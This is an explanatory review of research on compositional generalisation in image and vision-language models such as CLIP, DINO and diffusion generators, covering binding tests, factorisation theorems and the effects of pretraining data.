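When the tin turns blue, the score for "red" correctly falls and the score for "blue" rises. The model still fails because "a red tin" scores higher with both pictures. If one caption tends to score slightly higher in general, that difference can outweigh the effect of the edit when the pictures are almost identical. Random scores don't favour either caption, so they can pass more often than a model that has picked up some of the right information. The failure still matters for a search engine that ranks pictures by these scores, even if the model has some of that information.

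Comparing types of edit gives better evidence about binding. When the edit changed one object's colour, the 22 models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the time. When it swapped the colours of two objects in the same scenes, 21 of them passed no more than 5.8% of the time. The exception, DreamLIP, was trained on detailed descriptions of each picture and passed 18.6% of the time. A model that represented only a bag of concepts would also do worse on swaps, because a swap leaves the list of colours and objects unchanged.

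Delisle and Perona also argue that training on swapped captions doesn't transfer to edited pictures, because NegCLIP, which had this training, scored 7.0%, while a CLIP model trained on a different dataset scored 7.8%. But the original CLIP model of NegCLIP's size scored 4.4%, so the fine-tuning may have helped a little.

Delisle and Perona tested three generative models on 200 of the pairs, asking them to choose between two captions or two pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Gemini's score depended heavily on the order of the choices. When picking a picture for a caption, it was right 76.5% of the time if the correct picture came first and 30.0% if it came second.

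## How the variety of training examples affects unseen combinations

A training set can be enlarged by adding more images of the combinations it already contains or by adding new combinations. The CLEVR-HOPE experiments suggested that new combinations improve accuracy on unseen pairs more, but the types of pair compared also differed in other respects. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied quantity and variety separately, in a design simple enough to analyse mathematically. They were concerned about gaps in web data. LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple". They expect most combinations to remain rare however large such collections become, because there are so many possible combinations.

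### A grid of seen and unseen combinations

Suppose that images vary in colour and shape, with n values of each. The combinations form a grid with n rows, n columns and n² cells. The network trains on k cells in every row and every column, which makes nk cells in total, and the test uses the other n(n − k). With n = 4 and k = 2, the training cells are:

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
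|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | seen | seen | | |
| Colour 2 | | seen | seen | |
| Colour 3 | | | seen | seen |
| Colour 4 | seen | | | seen |

Every colour and every shape occurs equally often in training. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) requires only that each part occurs at least once, and treats a test with a new colour as interpolation or extrapolation rather than compositional generalisation.

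Images of the same combination differ in other ways, such as position or background, so the experimenter can add images without adding combinations, or add combinations while keeping the number of images fixed.

Uselis and colleagues used coloured handwritten digits, coloured abstract shapes, and several other sets of synthetic images, and repeated some experiments on photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch. It is a vision model rather than a VLM because it receives no text. Its two output layers each choose from a fixed list of labels, such as ten digits and ten colours. This task is easier than CLIP's, which also needs a text network to produce a matching vector. They also used the stage of each training run with the highest accuracy on the unseen combinations, so the scores reflect favourable conditions.

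### Four times the images, or twice the combinations

The drop in accuracy from seen to unseen combinations varied greatly between experiments. The paper reports a drop of 27% to 95% in one place and 60% to 80% in another, so it matters which experiments each range covers.

| Images | n | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several datasets, up to four times as many images | 3 | 1 | Accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations |
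| Coloured digits | 3 | 2 | Accuracy on the digit dropped by about 78% |
| Coloured digits, 60,000 images | 10 | 4 | 66.0% correct on unseen combinations |
| Coloured digits, 60,000 images | 10 | 8 | 95.1% correct on unseen combinations |
| Abstract shapes, 60,000 images | 14 | 13 | 80.1% correct on unseen combinations |

The first row is the main evidence that adding more images doesn't help, but it comes from an extreme case. When k is 1, each colour occurs with only one shape, so a model can predict both labels from colour alone, however many images of the same combinations it sees. The photographs provide a fairer test because Uselis and colleagues used two combinations per value, and more images still brought no improvement.

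In the second row, each digit was missing in one of three colours. Accuracy on seen combinations was close to 100%, so a drop of 78 points leaves about 22% on unseen ones, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. The network had probably learned to use colour to rule out a digit. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3 to 17 points.

The two rows with ten digits and ten colours give the clearest comparison. The number of combinations doubled from 40 to 80 while the total number of images stayed the same, so each combination had half as many images. The ResNet's accuracy on unseen combinations rose by 29 points, and the transformer's rose from 71.0% to 94.5%. On the abstract shapes, the transformer's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 57.3% when the number of images doubled from 60,000 to 120,000 with no added combinations.

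Accuracy also improved as the number of values, n, grew. In one series of experiments, only one combination per value was left out of training, so the share of combinations seen in training rose with n, from two thirds at n = 3 to nine tenths at n = 10. But accuracy improved in another series where k stayed fixed and that share fell as n rose. Accuracy therefore does not depend only on the share of combinations seen in training.

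Variety in the training examples didn't guarantee success on unseen combinations either. In the last row of the table, the network trained on 182 of 196 combinations and still got about a fifth of its answers wrong on the other 14.

### Three phases of learning

Uselis and colleagues then examined the vectors that the network passes to its output layers. They wanted to know whether a vector contains both properties and whether it has a simple structure. A representation is linearly factored if the vector for colour i and shape j is a sum,

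z(i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ

where aᵢ depends only on the colour and bⱼ only on the shape. The researchers measured how closely the real vectors followed this pattern with

R² = 1 − (squared distance of the vectors from the best sums) / (squared distance of the vectors from their average)

This score is 1 if every vector is exactly a sum and 0 if the sums predict the vectors no better than the overall average does. Three phases appeared as training covered more of the grid. The percentages in the first column are k/n, where n is the largest value each dataset allows.

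| Share of combinations seen | Properties a linear probe can read | Structure of the vectors | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Less than 80% correct | Colour and shape entangled | About the same as guessing |
| 25% to 75% | 100% correct | Sums begin to appear | 60% to 80% |
| More than 75% | 100% correct | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

The boundaries are approximate, and the paper's summary starts the middle phase at 10% instead of 25%. In the last phase, the directions for colour and shape were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.1 in the main text and below 0.2 in the summary.

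In the middle phase, a simple probe could read both properties from every image, yet the network often misclassified unseen combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained the probe on examples of all the combinations, which gave it an advantage. The network's output layers received vectors for new combinations that were not where one would expect from the familiar ones. A perfect probe score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle new combinations.

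Linear structure and accuracy rose together, but greater variety could have caused both independently. The argument that the structure itself helps is mathematical.

### Working out an unseen combination

Suppose that the training images include the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 2), with the colour first and the shape second, but not (1, 3). If the vectors are exact sums, then

z(1, 2) + z(2, 3) − z(2, 2) = (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₃) − (a₂ + b₂) = a₁ + b₃ = z(1, 3)

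The vector for the unseen pair is therefore the first plus the second minus the third. The invented vectors from the discussion of CLIP can serve as an example: red is (1, 2), blue is (3, 1), sphere is (2, 1) and cube is (1, 1). Then

red sphere + blue cube − blue sphere = (3, 3) + (4, 2) − (5, 2) = (2, 3)

which is the vector for a red cube. Without linear factorisation, the red cube's vector could be anywhere, and the other three would say nothing about it.

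Uselis and colleagues proved that if the vectors are linearly factored, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that is correct on all n(n − 2) unseen combinations. For ten digits in ten colours, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough. Even after training on 40, the ResNet got only 66.0% of the unseen combinations right.

The theorem has strong assumptions. The vectors must be exact sums, and other variation, such as position, must average out in the same way in every cell. The vectors for the colours and shapes must also be independent enough to span 2n − 1 dimensions (199 for 100 colours and 100 shapes), or 2n − 2 after subtracting their average. Uselis and colleagues note that this condition can fail as the number of values grows. The theorem shows that a correct classifier exists and gives a way to calculate it, but doesn't guarantee that ordinary training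 will find it.

Earlier guarantees of this kind also relied on sums. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) mentions Dong and Ma's 2022 results for additive models and describes the additive assumption as potentially quite restrictive. Its own assumption, which it presents as more realistic, applies the sum to an "energy" rather than directly to the labels.

### Whether the seen cells must connect

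The theorem's wording asks only for two combinations per value. Its proof, however, uses the diagonal band from the grid above, and the result does not hold for every arrangement. Consider this one:

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | seen | seen | | |
| Colour 2 | seen | seen | | |
| Colour 3 | | | seen | seen |
| Colour 4 | | | seen | seen |

Each value again occurs in two combinations, but no training image combines either of the first two colours with either of the last two shapes. Adding any vector s to a₁ and a₂ and subtracting it from b₁ and b₂ leaves all eight seen vectors unchanged, because the changes cancel within each sum. The same change shifts the vector for the unseen pair (1, 3) by s. Since s can be any vector, the training data cannot determine the vector for the unseen pair.

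The seen cells must therefore form one connected pattern. A graph can show whether they do, with a dot for every colour and every shape, and a line between each colour and shape seen together in training. If a path of lines leads from an unseen pair's colour to its shape, the pair can be worked out by alternately adding and subtracting the vectors along that path. The earlier calculation followed such a path, from colour 1 to shape 2 to colour 2 to shape 3.

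Connecting 2n dots takes at least 2n − 1 lines. For n = 4, the seven cells in one complete row and one complete column connect all the dots, but the eight cells in the two blocks do not. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) states the general condition. For two properties, it requires the equations from the seen cells to have rank 2n − 1, which they do exactly when the pattern is connected. One of the 2n equations in the 2025 proof follows from the others, although the proof describes them all as independent. The remaining 2n − 1 are enough for the theorem.

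This condition separates failures caused by the data from failures of learning. In the experiment with four times as many images, each colour was linked to a single shape, so the pattern had three disconnected pieces. Even a network with exactly linear vectors could not have inferred the unseen combinations from those images. With two combinations per value, the diagonal band is connected and the images contain the necessary information, but the ResNet did not learn to use it.

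CoGenT, the CLEVR test in which cubes and cylinders swap colours, also has a connected training set, but only because its spheres occur in every colour. Without the spheres, the data would split into two blocks like the ones above. A network with exactly linear vectors could calculate the vector for a red cube from those for a red sphere, a grey cube and a grey sphere.

### Pretrained CLIP and DINO

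Uselis and colleagues tested pretrained networks separately from those they trained themselves. The pretrained networks included CLIP's image network and several versions of DINO, a family of image networks trained without captions or labels. The researchers left these networks unchanged and worked only with the vectors the networks produced.

Their first test applied the theorem directly. They used two combinations per value to calculate a vector for each colour, shape or other property value, then used these vectors to classify the unseen combinations. If the networks' vectors had been exact sums, every answer would have been correct. No network reached 100%, though the best one exceeded 90% on at least one property in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. On rendered animals, all the networks identified the background more than 90% of the time.

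In the second test, the researchers trained small classifiers on the vectors of the seen combinations and tested them on the unseen ones, without making any assumption about sums. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the abstract shapes with two classifiers. One is linear, and the other has two hidden layers, which let it learn more complicated boundaries.

| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations, linear | 25%, hidden layers | 93% of combinations, linear | 93%, hidden layers |
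|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labelled photographs | 59 | 55 | 79 | 82 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60 | 67 | 80 | 92 |
| DINO, large transformer | 68 | 70 | 86 | 95 |
| CLIP, large transformer | 61 | 64 | 76 | 84 |

Pretraining helped these networks outperform a ResNet trained from scratch, but all of them still did much better when the small classifier was trained on more combinations. Adding hidden layers to the classifier helped most with DINO, so part of the information in DINO's vectors was not linearly decodable.

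The researchers created the abstract shapes themselves, so these exact shapes are unlikely to have appeared in the networks' pretraining data. For everyday properties such as the colours of digits, nobody controlled which combinations that data contained. The comparison does not list accuracy on seen combinations, so it is unclear how much of CLIP's remaining error comes from the new combinations and how much from difficulty in recognising such unusual shapes at all.

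### When vectors must be linear and at right angles

The 2025 theorem shows that linear factorisation makes generalisation possible. In the 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues proved a converse, that a model which generalises well enough must have linearly factorised vectors. They considered a fixed image network with a linear readout, which scores each property by a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. CLIP works this way when its text vectors serve as classifiers.

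They set three requirements. Divisibility means that the readout must be able to produce every combination, so some vector would lead it to answer "red" and "cube", another "red" and "sphere", and so on. Transferability means that a readout trained on any permitted training set must be correct on the whole grid. Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted sets must give every image the same probabilities.

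The proof covers properties with two values each, so m properties give 2ᵐ combinations. The training set can be any 2ᵐ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half, or a starting combination and m others that each differ from it in one property. For two colours and two shapes, both options allow any three of the four combinations, as in the simple test with the blue cube held out.

Under these requirements, each vector must be a sum of parts, one for each property, and changing one property must shift the vector at right angles to the shift from changing any other. With two colours and two shapes, the four vectors must be the corners of a rectangle.

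The proof relies on a known fact about gradient descent, the usual training method. When a linear readout can separate two classes, long training with the standard loss leads to the boundary with the widest margin, the largest gap to the nearest examples on either side. If the blue cube is missing from training, the only blue example is the blue sphere, which must then lie on the edge of the margin. If the blue sphere is missing instead, the blue cube must lie there. Stability requires the same boundary in both cases, so both blue objects are on the edge, and by the same argument so are both red ones. Shape therefore doesn't affect the score for colour, nor does colour affect the score for shape. The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes, and only a rectangle meets all these conditions.

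The example vectors show why representing each object as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector is not enough to guarantee correct classification of unseen combinations. Red sphere (3, 3), red cube (2, 3), blue sphere (5, 2) and blue cube (4, 2) are exact sums, but they form a slanted parallelogram. The table shows the widest-margin boundary between cubes and spheres when training omits one of the cubes.

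| Missing from training | Boundary | Position of the missing cube | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | x + 2y = 8.5 | (2, 3), where x + 2y = 8 | cube |
| Blue cube | x = 2.5 | (4, 2), where x = 4 | sphere |

The first boundary classifies all four objects correctly, so a suitable readout exists. Training finds it when the red cube is missing, but not when the blue cube is. If the four vectors formed a rectangle, training would find the same correct boundary in both cases. Uselis and colleagues prove more generally that, for properties with two values, linear, perpendicular vectors are sufficient for ordinary training to meet the requirements.

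The word "requires" in the paper's title holds only within this setting. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation, and it is demanding. A model could classify every unseen combination correctly and still violate stability if retraining on different combinations changed its probabilities slightly. The proof doesn't show that such a model must have linear vectors. The assumption of a linear readout still allows earlier non-linear layers, because they can count as part of the image network. But the vector must depend only on the image, which excludes VLMs that generate text and whose internal vectors also depend on the question.

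The setting also describes an image by a single list of properties, which Uselis and colleagues acknowledge leaves out spatial relations and binding (which properties belong to which object). In a scene with several objects, a plain sum of property vectors records only which concepts are present, so linear factorisation may help a model recognise a new kind of object but does not solve binding.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

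The researchers measured how close CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models come to this ideal, using rendered animals, simple two-dimensional shapes and photographs of objects. Many of the properties had more than two values, so the researchers used a natural extension of the proven result.

Sums of property vectors explained a moderate share of the variation, with R² between 0.4 and 0.6. A random baseline reached 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset, and every model exceeded the baseline for its dataset. These figures are not directly comparable with the R² above 0.8 in the grid experiments, because the later calculation uses only the directions relevant to the tested properties and rescales them so that a few dominant directions cannot inflate the score.

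The vectors came closer to meeting the second condition. Vectors for changes in different properties had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. A cosine of 0 would mean they were at right angles. Vectors for changes within one property, such as different steps in size, pointed in more similar directions, with a cosine of 0.53 to 0.55.

Uselis and colleagues also trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. As the theory predicts, models with more linear vectors were more accurate on unseen combinations in all three datasets, and an untrained network did worst on both measures. But the study compared existing models, and a better-trained network might have more linear vectors and more accurate answers for separate reasons. A more direct test would change one network's linearity and keep the rest of its training the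 same.

### Image generators

Variety also matters for models that produce images. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small. They trained the models on four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and three others that each differed from it in one property.

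The models first learned to draw the four training combinations. Around the 20th pass through the data, they could draw combinations that differed from a training example in one property. They became able to draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two, rather suddenly around the 40th pass. Okawa and colleagues explain that a picture is correct only if all its properties are, so the accuracies for the separate properties multiply. If each of three properties is independently right half the time, the whole picture is right 12.5% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the whole picture is right 73% of the time. When the researchers averaged the accuracies instead of multiplying them, progress looked much smoother, so part of the sudden jump comes from the scoring method.

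The choice of training combinations mattered too. In one experiment, the only small object in training was a blue triangle, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on additional combinations did not fix this, and sometimes made the model forget what it had learned before. The four training combinations would have been enough to work out the others if the model had represented pictures as exact sums. As with the ResNet and two combinations per value, the data contained the necessary information, but the model did not learn the representation needed to use it.

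In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined variety and quantity in more detail. They trained diffusion models from scratch on pictures of simple shapes and gave the instructions as numbers or labels, not sentences. With four shapes and eight colours, training on more combinations consistently improved performance on unseen ones when the total number of images was fixed. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently help.

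Sethi and colleagues also varied the number of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 images each time. A picture counted as correct only if its shape and colour were both correct. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of combinations that could connect all the shapes and colours, which is the number of shapes plus the number of colours, minus one.

| Shapes and colours | Combinations in training | Average colours per shape | Correct on unseen combinations | Fewest that could connect |
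|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 8 | 2 | 38.4% | 11 |
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 2 | 42.0% | 15 |
| 4 and 16 | 16 | 4 | 59.1% | 19 |
| 4 and 8 | 16 | 4 | 89.6% | 11 |
| 8 and 8 | 32 | 4 | 100% | 15 |
| 8 and 16 | 32 | 4 | 100% | 23 |

In the other six settings, each shape appeared in at least six colours on average, and accuracy was always 100%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that accuracy levels off at about six combinations per shape. They also note that they cannot separate the effect of this average from the effect of the total number of combinations using their twelve settings.

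Connectedness may explain part of the pattern. Two of the three lowest-scoring settings had too few combinations to connect all the values. With eight colours and eight combinations, for example, each colour occurs with only one shape, so a model can ignore the requested shape and choose one from the colour alone. In a related experiment with the same four shapes and eight colours, shape accuracy rose as training covered more combinations. However, the standard deviation between training runs in the first row was as large as the average, and several of the settings with perfect scores had only one run.

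More variety did not help with every pair of properties. For shape and number of objects, shape accuracy stayed between 10% and 14% as the nominal share of combinations in training rose from 25% to 75%. At 75%, most pictures contained objects that touched and merged into one outline, which the scoring program could not match to any shape. The low accuracy was partly due to a failure to draw objects separately, which the added combinations did little to fix.

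Models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles of up to about 24 pixels, but failed from 27 pixels on. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not extend that range. Within the training range, accuracy depended on how the model was given the size. When the input was a number, the model correctly drew 96.8% of circles with sizes between the training values. When CLIP's text network supplied the size from a sentence instead, it correctly drew only 13.3% of them in a single training run, although it still drew all the training sizes correctly.

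## How CLIP's results depend on its pretraining data

In the grid experiments, researchers chose which combinations to leave out of training. OpenAI made no such choice for CLIP and has not released the images and captions it used. Researchers therefore often study versions of CLIP that other groups trained on public web collections, such as LAION-400M, which was designed to resemble OpenAI's collection. To test CLIP on new combinations, researchers can search the public collection a model was trained on for combinations it lacks, or train their own version on data they have chosen.

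### Searching captions for missing combinations

A search usually relies on captions, which leave out much of what the pictures show. If a picture shows a giraffe beside a car but its caption mentions only the giraffe, the search will miss the combination. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a larger web collection, describe a spatial relation and only 1.7% give a number of objects. According to *DOS* (2025), over 63% of LAION-400M's captions contain fewer than three noun phrases. Peng and colleagues estimated overlap with COCO only for the much smaller collection used for fine-tuning.

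In *CREPE*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to search the training captions in full. They used a parser to extract "atoms" (objects, properties and relations) and "compounds" (combinations such as "black dog" or "man hugs child") from the captions of three public collections, with about 12 million, 15 million and 400 million images. They then labelled descriptions of Visual Genome photographs "seen compounds" if all their compounds occurred in the training captions, and "unseen compounds" if all their atoms did but at least one compound did not. CLIP had to pick the correct description over altered ones, for example "a grill on top of the porch" over "a grill underneath the porch".

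When the altered descriptions differed in one atom, models trained on the two smaller collections scored 3 to 5 points lower on unseen compounds than on seen ones. The drop was over 10 points for models trained on LAION-400M, and 12.5 for one of them. People made no mistakes on seen or unseen compounds.

The models with the most data had the largest drop, but Ma and colleagues point out that the other models did poorly on both groups, so their scores had less room to fall. The LAION-400M models may also have faced harder unseen compounds, because a compound missing from 400 million captions is probably stranger than one missing from 12 million. Unseen compounds probably also contain rarer words, in which case part of the drop comes from unfamiliar words rather than new combinations.

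*CREPE* also tests models on captions of four to twelve atoms. Accuracy fell towards chance as the captions grew longer, and training on a larger dataset did not clearly help. The scores on swapped words are hard to interpret because only about 70% of the swapped captions that people checked were actually wrong.

### The frequency of single objects

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, considered how often individual objects appeared in the pretraining data. They used two standard sets of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, and a list of 945 nouns. They counted an object as present in a training example if the caption mentioned it and an automatic image tagger found it in the picture. They classed a test example as an unseen combination if each of its objects occurred in training but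 no training example contained all of them.

CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a photograph, and passed if the right one was in its top ten. It did about as well on unseen combinations as on seen ones when searching for photographs, but slightly worse on unseen ones when searching for captions.

Wiedemer and colleagues then tried to predict success from the number of training examples f(o) that contain each object o. For an example with n objects, their measure is the geometric mean

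f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

If one object occurs a million times and the other 100 times, f_avg, the geometric mean, is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The geometric mean gives the rare object this much weight because a model that recognises objects independently must get each one right, so its success rates multiply, as they did for the properties in Okawa and colleagues' generated pictures.

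Success rose with f_avg on both seen and unseen combinations, for models trained on 3 million to 400 million images. Wiedemer and colleagues report that every fit was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but give no correlation coefficients. They conclude that CLIP learns to recognise objects separately and can recombine them.

However, their definition of "unseen" is broad. The giraffe beside the car would not count as a co-occurrence if the caption left out the car. A photograph with many objects counts as unseen if the full set is new, so a picture of a cat, a cup, a lamp and a laptop could qualify even if every pair of these objects is common. This may help explain why 89% to 98% of the examples counted as unseen when CLIP searched for captions, compared with 17% to 44% when it searched for photographs. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the difference to background objects that captions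 often omit.

The task also requires little recombination. A model that treats the caption as a bag of concepts could find the photograph with a giraffe and a car, since it doesn't matter which property belongs to which object. If the collection has fewer than ten pictures of giraffes, the model can succeed using only the giraffe. Wiedemer and colleagues themselves suggest that single-object frequencies may predict binding less well.

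### How often two words occur together

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured something else, whether two words share a caption more often than chance would predict. Their measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose a million captions include 10,000 with "broom" and 10,000 with "dustpan". By chance, the two words would appear together in 100 captions. If they appear together in 1,000, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. If they appear together in only 10, the PMI is about −2.3. A PMI of zero means the words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance.

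Qu and Xie calculated the PMI of word pairs in LAION-400M. They then used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each combining an object from one of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes with something else. CLIP had to name the ImageNet object. They also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. Finally, they tested LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that answers questions using CLIP's image network and a language model. For this model, they averaged the PMI of all word pairs in each question and its correct answer. The table's last column gives the difference in accuracy between the 5% of examples with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest.

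| Test | Model | Correlation of accuracy with PMI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | CLIP | 0.97 | 14 |
| Photographs with a pasted object | CLIP | 0.75 | 10 |
| Questions about writing in pictures | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.70 | 15 |
| Open questions about photographs | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.62 | 15 |
| Yes/no questions about photographs | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.80 | 4 |

The reported correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy must describe average accuracy over groups of pictures with similar PMI, because a 14-point difference between the extremes could only produce a correlation of about 0.1 across single pictures. It shows that the trend is very regular, but not that PMI almost determines whether CLIP gets a particular picture right. The size of the trend is measured by the gap between the extremes, which was only slightly smaller for the largest CLIP model (13.4 points) than for the smallest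 (14.8).

An image generator may draw a broom badly when it has to put a muffin next to it, but that can't explain the trend in the pasted pictures, where the main object comes from a real photograph. Qu and Xie also paired each class with objects across a range of PMI values, so the frequency of the class name is unlikely to explain the result.

Fine-tuning CLIP on pictures with pasted objects reduced the gap on new pictures of this kind from 10 points to 1, but made almost no difference on the generated pictures. NegCLIP's training on swapped captions had a similarly narrow effect.

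The LLaVA-1.5 results are harder to trace to CLIP. The model's language component has learned from text which words go together, so it could produce the same trend even with a perfect image network. Qu and Xie found nearly the same trend when they replaced the LAION-400M version of CLIP with OpenAI's. They suggest this is because web collections have similar statistics, but the shared language model would also explain it.

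Qu and Xie add that LLaVA-1.5 says "yes" more readily when the words in a question often occur together. The correlation was 0.77, but only for questions whose correct answer was "yes", where saying "yes" more often also means being right more often. The correlation could therefore reflect either a bias or better recognition. Testing questions whose correct answer is "no" would distinguish the two.

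### Whether the two findings conflict

Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that CLIP recombines objects it has never seen together, whereas Qu and Xie concluded that CLIP depends on how often objects occur together. The two results are compatible, because an unseen pair doesn't necessarily have a low PMI. If two words each appear in 10,000 of 400 million captions, they would appear together by chance in 0.25 captions on average, so it is unremarkable if they never do. Two words that each appear in 4 million captions would appear together by chance in 40,000. If they appear together in only 400, their PMI is about −4.6, but Wiedemer and colleagues would count them as a seen combination.

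Among pairs that never meet, the two measures even move in opposite directions. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Qu and Xie add 1 to the number of captions that contain both words. For two words that never meet in N captions, this gives roughly

PMI ≈ log N − log f(a) − log f(b) = log N − 2 log f_avg

Wiedemer and colleagues found that CLIP does best on unseen pairs of common objects. Among unseen pairs, those with more common objects have lower pointwise mutual information (PMI), so CLIP would do worst on them if accuracy depended on PMI alone. The frequency of the individual objects must therefore also matter. That frequency cannot be the only factor either, because Qu and Xie found that the second object had an effect when the main object belonged to the same class.

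The tasks also differ, because the retrieval caption mentions both objects, so recognising either one helps, whereas in the classification task the second object is a distraction. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP approximately represents the two objects separately and adds their vectors. Even if it did this exactly, the second object could still mislead it. For example, let broom = (2, 1), dustpan = (2, 0), stove = (1, 2) and muffin = (0, 2), so that objects often captioned together point in similar directions. The vectors for "broom" and "stove" have the same length, so comparing dot products gives the same ranking as comparing cosines.

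| Picture | Vector | Score for "broom" | Score for "stove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broom and dustpan | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| Broom and muffin | (2, 3) | 7 | 8 |

CLIP would correctly name a broom pictured next to a dustpan but call the same broom a stove if it were next to a muffin, because the muffin shifts the image's vector towards things that muffins usually appear with. Even a model that recombines objects perfectly in this sense would be more accurate on pairs with high pointwise mutual information (PMI), which are pairs that appear together in the pretraining data more often than chance would predict.

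Qu and Xie's result therefore doesn't show that CLIP stores pairs as single units, and CLIP may still be sensitive to which objects go together despite Wiedemer and colleagues' result. Testing both retrieval and classification on the same pictures would show how much f_avg and PMI each affect CLIP's performance on each task.

### Removing drawings from the training data

Searches of this kind can only find correlations, because they don't change the data. To test whether the data causes a model's results, researchers have to train models on different data. They have done this mainly by varying image styles, which are easier to sort than combinations of objects.

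CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than earlier networks trained on photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether this was because CLIP had already seen the test images. When CLIP was retrained from scratch without near-duplicates of the test images, it lost only 10.8% of its accuracy on one set of sketches and 4.8% on a set of mixed artworks.

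But many other drawings were still in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 images by hand and trained classifiers to find the rest. At least 7.9% of the images in a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, about 16 million, were drawings, paintings or similar renditions. After the earlier removal of near-duplicates, the share was still at least 6.4%. When they trained CLIP on photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions, so much of its apparent ability to handle a new style had come from training on that style.

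### Training CLIP on chosen styles and objects

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled both the styles and the objects in CLIP's training data. They asked, for instance, whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches of cats only, can recognise a sketch of a dog.

The training data combined ImageNet-Captions, which is mostly photographs, with images from DomainNet, which shows 345 classes of object in several styles. It left out 15 classes, including penguins, pizzas and saxophones, in the style being tested, but still included photographs of these objects. The table gives accuracy on the 15 classes in the tested style, with all 345 class names as possible answers, so guessing would score 0.3%.

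| Training data | Clipart | Sketches | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20.3 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| Photographs and the other styles | 27.4 | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| Photographs and 330 classes in the tested style | 17.1 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
| Photographs, the other styles and 330 classes in the tested style | 27.6 | 28.1 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus the 15 classes in the tested style | 36.6 | 44.3 | 51.5 |

Adding other styles improved accuracy on clipart and sketches, much as variety helped in the small grids. But the last two rows, which differ only in whether the model had seen the 15 classes in the tested style, were still 9.0 points apart for clipart and 16.2 for sketches. When Kempf and colleagues added the missing images in steps, accuracy on these two styles rose roughly in proportion to the number added and reached the top score only when all the images were included.

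Training on sketches of 330 classes did not noticeably help a model recognise sketches of other things, such as penguins, though one would expect it to. When the other styles were present, adding these sketches lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. Adding clipart of the 330 classes to photographs alone lowered accuracy on clipart from 20.3% to 17.1%. These differences are small, and accuracy hardly changed in the other two comparisons for these styles.

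Kempf and colleagues suspected that because every sketch in training showed one of the 330 classes, the model learned that sketches never show anything else, such as a penguin. A model trained on CoGenT can similarly learn that cubes are never red. To test this, they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, compared with 30.1% for a model that had seen no sketches from the added data. Seeing sketches therefore helped as long as it didn't teach the model to rule out the correct answer.

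The replacement sketches came from another dataset, so they may also have helped for other reasons. In a further experiment, Kempf and colleagues kept these sketches and varied how many of the 330 classes they added. With a few exceptions, accuracy was higher when they added fewer classes, which supports their explanation. Ordinary image classifiers, which have no text network, showed the same pattern.

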